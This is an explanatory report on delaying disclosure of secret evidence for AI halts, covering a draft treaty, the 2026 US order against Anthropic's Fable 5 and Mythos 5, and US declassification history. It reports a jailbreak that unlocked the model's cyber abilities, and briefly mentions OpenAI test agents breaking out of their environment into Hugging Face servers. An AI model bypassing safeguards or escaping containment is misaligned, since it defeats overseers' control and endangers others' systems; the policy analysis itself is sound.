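# Delayed and retrospective disclosure of the evidence behind international AI decisions

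## What does it mean to disclose the evidence for an AI halt later?

Delayed disclosure means keeping the evidence for a decision secret at the time and releasing it later. Governments do this with intelligence files and cabinet papers, and some central banks do it with transcripts of their meetings. This matters for AI because researchers have drafted treaties under which states would stop or limit the training of the most powerful models, and the states might be unable to publish some of their evidence when they make that decision. The evidence may have come from a spy, or it could resemble instructions for a weapon. Officials can promise to release it later, but how much that promise means depends on who will be allowed to see the evidence and who can postpone its release.

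### Who could order a halt

A capability-triggered halt is an agreed stop to AI training above a set size, which takes effect when testers find that a model has a specified dangerous capability. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and engineers measure its size by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The treaty body is the international organisation that would make this finding and order the halt.

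No such organisation exists, and nobody has ordered an international halt. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which complained that the world has no tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. The halts so far have been narrower. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said a security breach had forced the company to pause its own training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported a partial pause at Anthropic, a rival developer. In June 2026 the US government shut down two Anthropic models, but that was one state acting on a company in its own territory.

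Heads of AI companies said in September 2026 that development needs to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. In December, Kaplan was still describing the drawbacks of one candidate measure for limits that each company would adopt on its own (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The United States and China had reached the stage of a proposed notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

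Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A warning sign that triggers a brake is roughly a capability-triggered halt. Secret evidence is a bigger problem for such a pact, because a state that distrusts its rival has no reason to take the rival's word that the sign has appeared.

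### A treaty text to work from

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a complete draft treaty with commentary. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body of experts and inspectors, led by a Director-General, would work under the council, and either council member could veto the body's decisions.

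The draft's main limit is based on computation. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but they use computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. Only one clause, in Article IV, makes capabilities a reason to halt training. If monitoring of a permitted run turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it thinks them safe. The Director-General can also change the FLOP limits at once where inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Neither power requires its holder to publish the evidence.

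The provisions on secrecy are much more detailed. The technical body must protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and after a short-notice inspection they may give the council only information relevant to the agreement. The technical body and the member states may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. If one state accuses another of a breach, the council can have the technical body hold closed sessions on the accusation.

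The technical body must, however, hand everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, unfiltered, so that each can check compliance. Yet Scher and colleagues also count on states' own intelligence services as a key source of information. Their commentary suggests that the technical body might adapt originator control, the rule that whoever supplied secret information must consent before anyone else releases it. It is hard to see how this rule could be combined with unfiltered sharing. If an American agency gave the technical body something it had intercepted from a Chinese laboratory, China would receive it too. The agency would probably keep the raw material and offer a summary. In that case, the technical body would never hold the best evidence and could not disclose it later.

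Two provisions deal with publication. A state that takes a "protective action", which can range from cyber sabotage to a strike on a data centre, must issue a public statement at the start or "as soon as security permits". The statement must give the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping, but it need not give the evidence. The Director-General may also share details from the technical body's reviews of models with the public, but only if he or she judges that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

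The council reviews whether each protective action is necessary and proportionate. Its decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own action. A conference of all member states would meet every three years to review how the agreement is working, but it would have no mandate to reopen the evidence for a particular order. None of the fifteen articles provides for an opening date for secret evidence, a sealed file or an outside reviewer. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration, however, and leave much to annexes. They also observe that a confidentiality rule has not stopped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, from publishing regular and detailed reports. Negotiators could add an article on disclosure without changing much else.

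### Two reasons for secrecy

Source-revealing evidence is evidence that officials keep secret because publishing it would expose how, or from whom, they obtained it. A treaty body would rely heavily on such evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research. Those for finding covert projects include whistleblowers, intercepted communications, interviews with researchers, and financial intelligence on hiring and chip rentals. If the treaty body publishes an intercepted message, the target changes how it communicates. If it publishes a whistleblower's account, colleagues can often work out who gave it. Nuclear inspectors already face this problem. The paper cites the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment, in which the IAEA used satellite imagery and documents from member states.

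Hazardous evidence is evidence that officials keep secret because its content would help someone cause harm. It would be just as dangerous if it had come from an open laboratory with everyone's consent. The precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone writes it down, whether or not they work for the government, until officials decide that publication is safe. For an AI halt, the category covers more than weapons. The draft treaty forbids states to publish prohibited AI research, so the category would also include a document describing a cheaper way to train a powerful model, which would help someone break the halt.

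The distinction between source-revealing and hazardous evidence affects what a treaty body could say on the first day. With source-revealing evidence, it can sometimes publish the gist and hide the origin, but not if only six people ever read the document, because the gist alone could then expose the source. With hazardous evidence, it can say who ran a test, when and on which model, while withholding what the model produced.

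The two kinds also age differently. Sources retire and interception methods go out of date, so releasing evidence about them on a fixed date makes some sense. A method for making a pathogen becomes safer if a vaccine arrives, not because ten years have passed, and keeping it secret becomes pointless if it is already in textbooks. Some documents will be of both kinds, and they stay secret until neither reason for secrecy applies.

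### An invented halt

In an invented case, a treaty body imposes a renewable twelve-month halt on all large training runs. It announces that a model has crossed the treaty's danger line and says little more. The decision rests on two secret items. One is an AI laboratory's internal memo, which a member state's intelligence service intercepted. The other is a test showing that a model gives real help with a biological weapon. The memo is source-revealing evidence and the test is hazardous evidence.

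Either the memo or the test could mislead. The memo might be a forgery or a worried employee's guess. The test has to meet a higher standard than it may seem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional treaty, cites a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may still be unable to help a non-expert build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would unambiguously persuade both policymakers and the public that a pause is justified, but a secret test can persuade only policymakers.

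*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists further difficulties when one state tests another's model: confirming that it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having a test that works. To settle any of these questions, a later examiner of the hypothetical halt would need the raw records, not just a summary written by the people who ordered it.

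The halt lasts twelve months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains that most proposals to limit AI development include an end to the limits, because broad restrictions give up the benefits of the technology. When the term ends, the treaty body has to decide again whether to continue the halt, quite possibly based on the same memo and the same test.

### Three ways to open the evidence

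Sunset declassification is a rule that secrecy ends on a set date or after a set event unless someone acts to extend it. A forgotten file is therefore declassified, which would not happen under the 1946 nuclear rule. For the intercepted memo, the treaty might set ten years and allow an extension only if the intercepting state shows that its source is still at risk. If that state also keeps originator control, the memo stays closed until the state consents, even after the ten years have passed.

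A sealed record is a file closed to everyone outside a named group until a fixed date or event. Unlike a sunset rule, which can cover a whole class of papers scattered across many offices, it applies to one particular file. If the treaty body assembles that file on the day of the decision, it preserves the material the members had before anyone knew how the halt would turn out. For the biological test, the sensible trigger for opening it is probably an event, such as the arrival of a countermeasure, and somebody has to judge whether that has happened.

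In post hoc independent review, people who did not make the decision examine the secret evidence afterward and judge whether the decision was justified. This can happen much sooner than the other two, because the evidence does not have to be safe to make public.

| Device | Who sees the evidence at first | Who sees it later, and when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset declassification | Officials with clearance | The public, on the set date or event | The drafters of the rule, then whoever can extend the secrecy |
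| Sealed record | The named group | Whoever the terms of the seal admit, usually the public, on the fixed date or event | Those who seal the file, then the custodian who has to open it |
| Post hoc independent review | The decision-makers and their staff | The reviewers, once they have a mandate; the public gets their findings and perhaps never the evidence | Whoever appoints the reviewers, and whoever can cut passages from their report |

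A treaty could combine all of them by sealing the file on the first day, having reviewers examine it within the year, and publishing the memo a decade later.

### Reviewers and the public

Disclosing the evidence for an AI halt later can mean showing it to reviewers or releasing it to the public, and promises of disclosure often don't specify which. If only reviewers see the evidence, the public learns what they concluded and has to trust them. Public release lets anyone with the expertise check the reasoning, including the people the halt put out of business.

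A current example of the first arrangement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know the conclusions and roughly what evidence is missing. METR also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which gives readers more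 reason to want to see it themselves.

This review did not concern a halt, and the withheld information was mainly commercial. Anthropic, the company under review, also decided what to redact, and said it removed information that could speed up other developers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Reviewers would see more under this plan, but it doesn't settle what they can publish.

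An international halt adds another audience, the other member states. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would see all the evidence, and the council could choose to brief selected other states. A government that wasn't briefed would have to obey the halt on evidence that only its rivals had read. In the invented case, reviewers acceptable to the unbriefed governments could read the memo and the test in month eleven and report before the vote on renewal. If the record were instead sealed for thirty years, the halt could be renewed as many as twenty-nine times before the record opened.

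## What happened when the US government halted two AI models without publishing its evidence?

The closest real event to the invented halt came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. The department published neither the order nor the evidence behind it. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, and the department lifted the controls eighteen days later. Officials announced no plan to release the evidence later, so the episode can't show whether governments keep promises to disclose evidence later. It is still useful because parts of what the department had withheld came out within days, mostly through people with a stake in the dispute.

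### The order of 2 June

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). He gave federal agencies sixty days to devise a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Companies that joined the framework would give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

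The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Trump's order does not authorise mandatory licensing or define a covered frontier model. The agencies still had seven weeks to finish both tasks when the government acted against Anthropic. The Commerce Department used export-control law instead.

### The shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the version for general use, has strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. The worry was therefore that somebody would "jailbreak" Fable 5, bypassing its safeguards, and get the abilities of Mythos 5.

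The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters often come before broader restrictions, which the government does publish.

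The letters stay private. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a general export rule normally goes through public notice and comment, but a letter takes effect immediately. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so nobody else needs to read it to comply. In the chip cases, privacy presumably also keeps a suspected buyer from learning that it is under scrutiny. These reasons are much weaker for a letter that took a product away from users worldwide.

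S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

### What each side made public

The public first heard about the order from Anthropic, the company that had to obey it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company described the report's findings as a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

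The government's account emerged gradually. By 13 June an unnamed US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The same day, Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had prompted the letter by taking concerns to the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

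David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein presented alongside Anthropic's on 15 June. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said officials first phoned to ask the company to pull Fable 5 within ninety minutes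 and gave no details. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice and that it keeps those discussions private.

The text of the letter leaked next. Bloomberg News reported on it on 16 June, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of Bloomberg's story, reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary. He did cite laws that allow controls on civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

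That citation is only weak evidence of concern about Chinese access to the models. The letter covered nationals of every country, including allies, and both Sacks and the officials who spoke to Fox Business talked about the jailbreak.

Four days after the order, outsiders knew roughly what the letter said and that Amazon had probably supplied the evidence. If officials had hoped to keep Amazon's role secret, they succeeded for only about a day. Outsiders still had two incompatible descriptions of the evidence itself, and they couldn't check either one.

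### Anthropic's test of weaker models

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave the most specific account of the evidence. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tested, at least eight, could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security.

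This result comes from Anthropic, which had a product to get back on the market and was preparing a stock market listing. Its post named the models but did not disclose the prompts, the number of attempts or how much help each model received, any of which could change the result. The test also covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic understood this to be the only potential jailbreak anyone had shared with the government, but Fox Business's account involved six companies and a much wider breach. A neutral examiner would need to see Amazon's report, anything the other five companies submitted, and Anthropic's test records.

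The obvious candidate was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the original and improved versions of Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the original safeguards, its view fits poorly with the order its own department had issued. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's conclusion, and safeguards that are very strong in general can still fail against one technique.

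### How the order ended

In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that safeguards against "diversion risks" were now adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

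By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller system that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more requests that were harmless. Lutnick's explanation, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, was that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and that officials had spent two weeks analysing Fable 5. This explained why the model was acceptable now, but he did not address whether the evidence had justified the order in the first place.

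Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, The Next Web (2026) reported. There was a real legal issue to argue, because it isn't clear that letting a foreigner use a model on a company's own servers counts as an export. But Legion dropped the case once access to the models returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane.

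A general weakness of relying on litigation to bring out secret evidence is that a short-lived order can end before a judge gets to the facts, and the people with the most reason to sue then lose interest. A review that the law required in advance would not depend on someone still wanting to sue.

### The secret framework

The voluntary framework from Trump's June order was ready by the deadline at the start of August, but the White House would not say what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that officials planned to show it only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

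The two usual reasons for secrecy don't obviously apply to the framework. It is a procedure, so it has no informant to protect, and the hazardous details belong in the separate, classified benchmarks. One official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The American non-profit filed the lawsuit on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records.

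Protect Democracy had submitted its requests on 7 August. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) requested the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It did not request the evidence behind the June order, so even granting it in full would not release that evidence.

The lawyers' argument for speed applies to any plan for delayed disclosure in AI. Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and the government may apply the framework to each one. Protect Democracy argues that by the time an ordinary lawsuit ends, the government will have made several rounds of decisions under rules that outsiders could not read.

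The complaint also has an example of faster disclosure. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' activity. However, no law required OpenAI to open its records.

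In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. The administration also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month. But it later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### CAISI stops publishing

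CAISI had given the public information about what AI models can do. Shortly after the June order, officials told it to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June the office of Republican Senator Budd (2026) released his letter urging the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna demanded specific justifications for blocking the reports and removing two of CAISI's leaders (*Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, 2026).

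The pause doesn't seem to have been total. The website of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists items on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out after the reported instruction. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That would make CAISI a poor choice to review a White House decision afterwards, however good its testers are.

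### The standards critics proposed

De Mooy, a policy consultant, made the most detailed proposal for what the government should publish (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). She accepts that some of the testing has to stay classified. She bases her proposal on older export-control practice, in which officials published the thresholds that triggered controls, such as encryption key length, but kept their assessment methods secret.

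For AI, she wants the government to publish which kinds of capability trigger a review and what standard of evidence it applies. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and stated their reasons. The developer would get a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to a different authority.

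De Mooy's proposal would give the public less information than the developer, but it asks for prompt notice of any restriction and its stated basis, and for annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, had asked for much the same after the shutdown, including a written reason and independent checks on the decision (*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*).

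De Mooy's proposed rules would have required the Commerce Department to give a public reason on 12 June, and would have given Anthropic more than verbal evidence to answer. They would make a secret decision easier to challenge at the time, but they set no date for releasing the classified findings, so historians and the public might never see the whole file.

### How far this carries over to a training halt

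Much of the episode depended on the models already being in use. Customers noticed the shutdown at once, and Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with rival models that anyone could try. A training halt would interrupt work the public never sees. The developer of an unreleased model might be able to respond to a finding about it, but outsiders would have no model to test.

The fault also took little time to fix. A dangerous capability that appears during training may have no quick fix, and the halt would then last for months. Eighteen days is too short to learn how long companies and governments would put up with an unexplained order.

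A treaty body would probably also face the problem of who speaks first, because it would have to tell developers and member states something to make them stop, and any of them could publish its own version. It could forbid them to talk, but this would be hard to enforce against a laboratory whose government resented the halt.

An international halt would also raise suspicion about motives, and the suspicion might be worse. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the controls. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Without the evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had acted for security reasons or out of a grudge. The United States and China would each have at least as much reason to suspect the other of using a halt to hold back a competitor.

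Allied governments were in roughly the same position as treaty members that had received no briefing. Some had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and they lost access to it without having a say in the decision. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Treaty members would have agreed to the procedure beforehand, but the events of June 2026 do not show whether such agreement makes an unexplained order easier to accept.

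## Do sealed records open when promised?

US officials never promised to publish their evidence about Fable 5, but governments have promised to open many other secret records after a set time. Archives show that most of these records come out eventually. The ones people have wanted longest tend to come out last, usually because somebody kept a right to object to their release, and sometimes because nobody had checked that they were safe to release.

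### How an American secret expires

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 governs most secret information in the United States. Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law, and its secrecy has no expiry date. Goitein (2023) explained the order to a Senate committee in *Modernizing the Government’s Classification System*. When classifying information, an official must decide when the secrecy will end, by naming a date or an event such as the end of a military operation. The default is ten years, and the official can choose up to twenty-five if the information is sensitive enough. In several past years, officials chose a twenty-five-year term more often than one of ten years or less.

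Only 1,491 officials had the authority to make original classification decisions in 2021. But more than four million people hold security clearances, and anyone who repeats a secret in a new document has to mark that document secret too. Agencies counted nearly 50 million of these secondary decisions in 2017, against fewer than 60,000 original ones. The government has published no such figures since then because the agencies' data were so poor, according to Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

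When the chosen date arrives, usually nothing happens. Goitein pointed out in a 2018 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that agencies have no regular system for reviewing documents on the date marked on them. Unless a member of the public requests a document, it probably won't be reviewed until it is twenty-five years old.

At twenty-five years, US records of permanent historical value "shall be automatically declassified whether or not the records have been reviewed", except for information in nine exempt categories. Goitein told senators that agencies have ignored this requirement entirely. At fifty years, only two categories normally remain exempt: information that would identify a human intelligence source, and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. These closely resemble source-revealing and hazardous evidence. Beyond seventy-five years, an agency needs special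 permission to keep anything secret. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises the system, and in August ISOO (2026) replaced its list of the exemptions in force at all three ages.

These rules can keep some records secret for decades. This year an appeals panel kept a 1963 telegram closed in its entirety to protect human intelligence, according to ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026* (2026). If an American agency had intercepted the memo in the invented halt, it could probably keep the memo closed for fifty years, provided the interception method stayed in use. If an employee had leaked the memo instead, the agency could try to keep it closed for seventy-five.

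### Why automatic release became page-by-page review

*A “Drop Dead” Date for Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2021) describes a much simpler rule that Steven Garfinkel, who ran the oversight office in the 1990s, wanted. Every record would lose its secrecy at a fixed age, without anyone having to review or stamp it. Garfinkel settled on forty years because his office had declassified more than 99% of the material it examined at that age. The first draft of President Clinton's 1995 order on secrecy included this limit.

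Campaigners for openness, including Aftergood, objected that forty years was too long. Clinton cut the period to twenty-five years but added the nine exemptions, which defeated the purpose. An exemption for information that identifies an informant might apply to one sentence in a box of papers, but somebody has to read the whole box to find that sentence, and the harmless pages stay closed until then.

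*Secrecy's End*, a 2021 law review article by Hathaway, quotes Garfinkel calling the result "enforced systematic review". He said that older information stayed secret for only two or three reasons, mainly that it came from a foreign government or would reveal intelligence sources or methods. Agencies could also exempt whole series of files. When a document contains several agencies' secrets, each agency wants to read it.

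Reviewers have good reason to be cautious. Goitein told the senators that an official who releases something sensitive faces harsh penalties, while nobody has suffered serious consequences for keeping a harmless document secret.

Aftergood later came to support a final date. He would allow rare exceptions for old documents that still posed a real threat, and he accepts that the rule would not cover nuclear secrets or information controlled by treaty.

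Unlike Garfinkel's boxes, the evidence for an AI halt would be a small selection of very sensitive papers, so there is no reason to expect 99% of it to be harmless after forty years. At a few thousand pages, it would also be short enough for a team to check in weeks, so a treaty body that failed to open it could hardly blame the workload. But the treaty's drafters would still have to choose between an early opening date with exceptions and a late one without them.

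### The appeals panel

Anyone can ask an American agency to review a particular secret document. If the agency refuses, the requester can take the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which Clinton created in 1995. The requester can also go to the panel if the agency takes more than a year to answer the request or more than 180 days to answer an internal appeal. The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the White House's National Security Council and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The CIA joins when a case involves its information.

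The panel decides by majority, so other agencies can outvote the one that wants secrecy. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) gives an early example. Defence agencies had withheld the substance of a 1964 memo to President Johnson about emergency authority to use nuclear weapons, and in 1998 the panel released all of it. An agency that loses has sixty days to appeal to the president.

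The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) reports that the panel ruled on 3,168 documents between 1996 and 2019. It released 998 in full and 1,367 in part, and upheld the agency's refusal on the other 803. These figures show that other officials with the same clearances often disagree with an agency's refusal. They don't mean that three-quarters of all old secrets are unjustified, because requesters presumably appeal when they think they can win.

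The panel's problem is its backlog of appeals, which grew from 221 in 2010 to 1,250 in 2018 and 1,286 in 2019. In 2019 it received 60 appeals and decided 24. At that pace, clearing the existing backlog would have taken more than fifty years. Unredacted attributed the large number of cases to the panel's good reputation and to failures in the wider system. The staff asked people in the queue whether they were still interested, and no one withdrew.

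The backlog has since levelled off. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reported 1,195 pending appeals in 2024, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reported over 1,200 in August 2026. More than half of these appeals reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. Procedures that ISOO (2026) issued the same month let the panel send such cases back to the agency, which then gets another year, or another 180 days for an internal appeal. The procedures set no penalty for missing the second deadline.

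One of the oldest cases ended on 31 August 2026, when the panel released 38 documents from the files of Louis Nichols, an assistant director of the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover. The newest dated from 1975. The appeal was number 2008-026, and each number begins with the fiscal year in which the appeal arrived, according to the National Archives' *ISCAP Appeals Status Log*, so the requester had waited about eighteen years.

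The panel's voting rule would be hard to copy in a treaty body run by the United States and China alone, because nobody could outvote the state that wanted the file closed. The treaty could instead require the file to open on the scheduled date unless both members agreed to keep it sealed longer. Either member could then force disclosure, whereas a rule requiring both to approve the opening would let either one block it.

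### The Kennedy files

The records on President Kennedy's assassination are probably the best-known American test of a fixed opening date. In 1992 Congress ordered agencies to gather all their records on it into one collection. It created an independent five-member board to decide which could stay closed temporarily, and required agencies to release everything by 26 October 2017. After that, only the president could keep records closed, by certifying that an identifiable harm to defence, intelligence, law enforcement or foreign relations outweighed the public interest.

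The board worked from 1994 to 1998 and opened most of the collection of about five million pages. When the final deadline came, President Trump released about 2,800 more records but let agencies withhold others for six months. In April 2018 he gave them until October 2021. President Biden postponed the release again, citing the pandemic, and opened thousands of documents in stages. In 2023 he certified that the remaining passages could stay secret until events listed in each agency's plan occurred, such as the death of a named person.

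Trump ordered a full release in January 2025, and the National Archives began posting the papers that March. Most of these documents were already public with passages blacked out, and the FBI had just reported finding about 2,400 related records that it had never handed over. Officials worked so quickly that the files went online with the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, some of them still alive. Page-by-page review is meant to catch such disclosures, and setting an absolute deadline would mean accepting some of them in order to open everything.

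Hathaway uses the Kennedy files to illustrate the failure of the twenty-five-year rule. They are a slightly awkward example, because Congress had put them under a separate law with an independent board and a much stronger presumption of release. The board did its job well, and the delays came after it closed, when the decision belonged to a president whose own agencies were asking for more time.

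### The 9/11 Commission's own files

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001, gave its records to the National Archives in 2004 and asked for them to be opened from January 2009. The Archives opened part of the collection that month, but agencies still had to clear the classified papers, and the most important of these stayed closed.

The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, singled out two sets of 9/11 Commission papers in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), complaining that officials had kept them secret against the Commission's stated wishes. One was the Commission's 7,000-word summary of the material on al-Qaeda and Afghanistan in the president's daily intelligence briefings from the three years before the attacks. The other was seventeen interview records, mostly with senior officials.

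Some of the Commission's papers had already come out. The appeals panel declassified 26 documents in January 2021 (case 2012-156), according to ISOO's *9/11 Commission Records Declassified by the ISCAP*. A redacted interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney followed in 2022. The Board filed an appeal for the short summary that year. It did not ask for the briefings themselves because several agencies would have had to examine a large volume of very sensitive material, brogers (2026) explained in *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* on the Board's blog.

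The summary still took four years to come out. In June 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board wrote to President Trump, the National Security Council told the appeals panel to review the records, and the summary was released on 11 September, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the attacks. The Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) lists five interviews released with the summary, but not the Commission's interviews with President Clinton and Vice President Gore.

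The review finished within three months of the White House taking an interest. This suggests that the difficulty of the work caused little of the delay, and that the anniversary contributed more to the papers' release than the Commission's request did.

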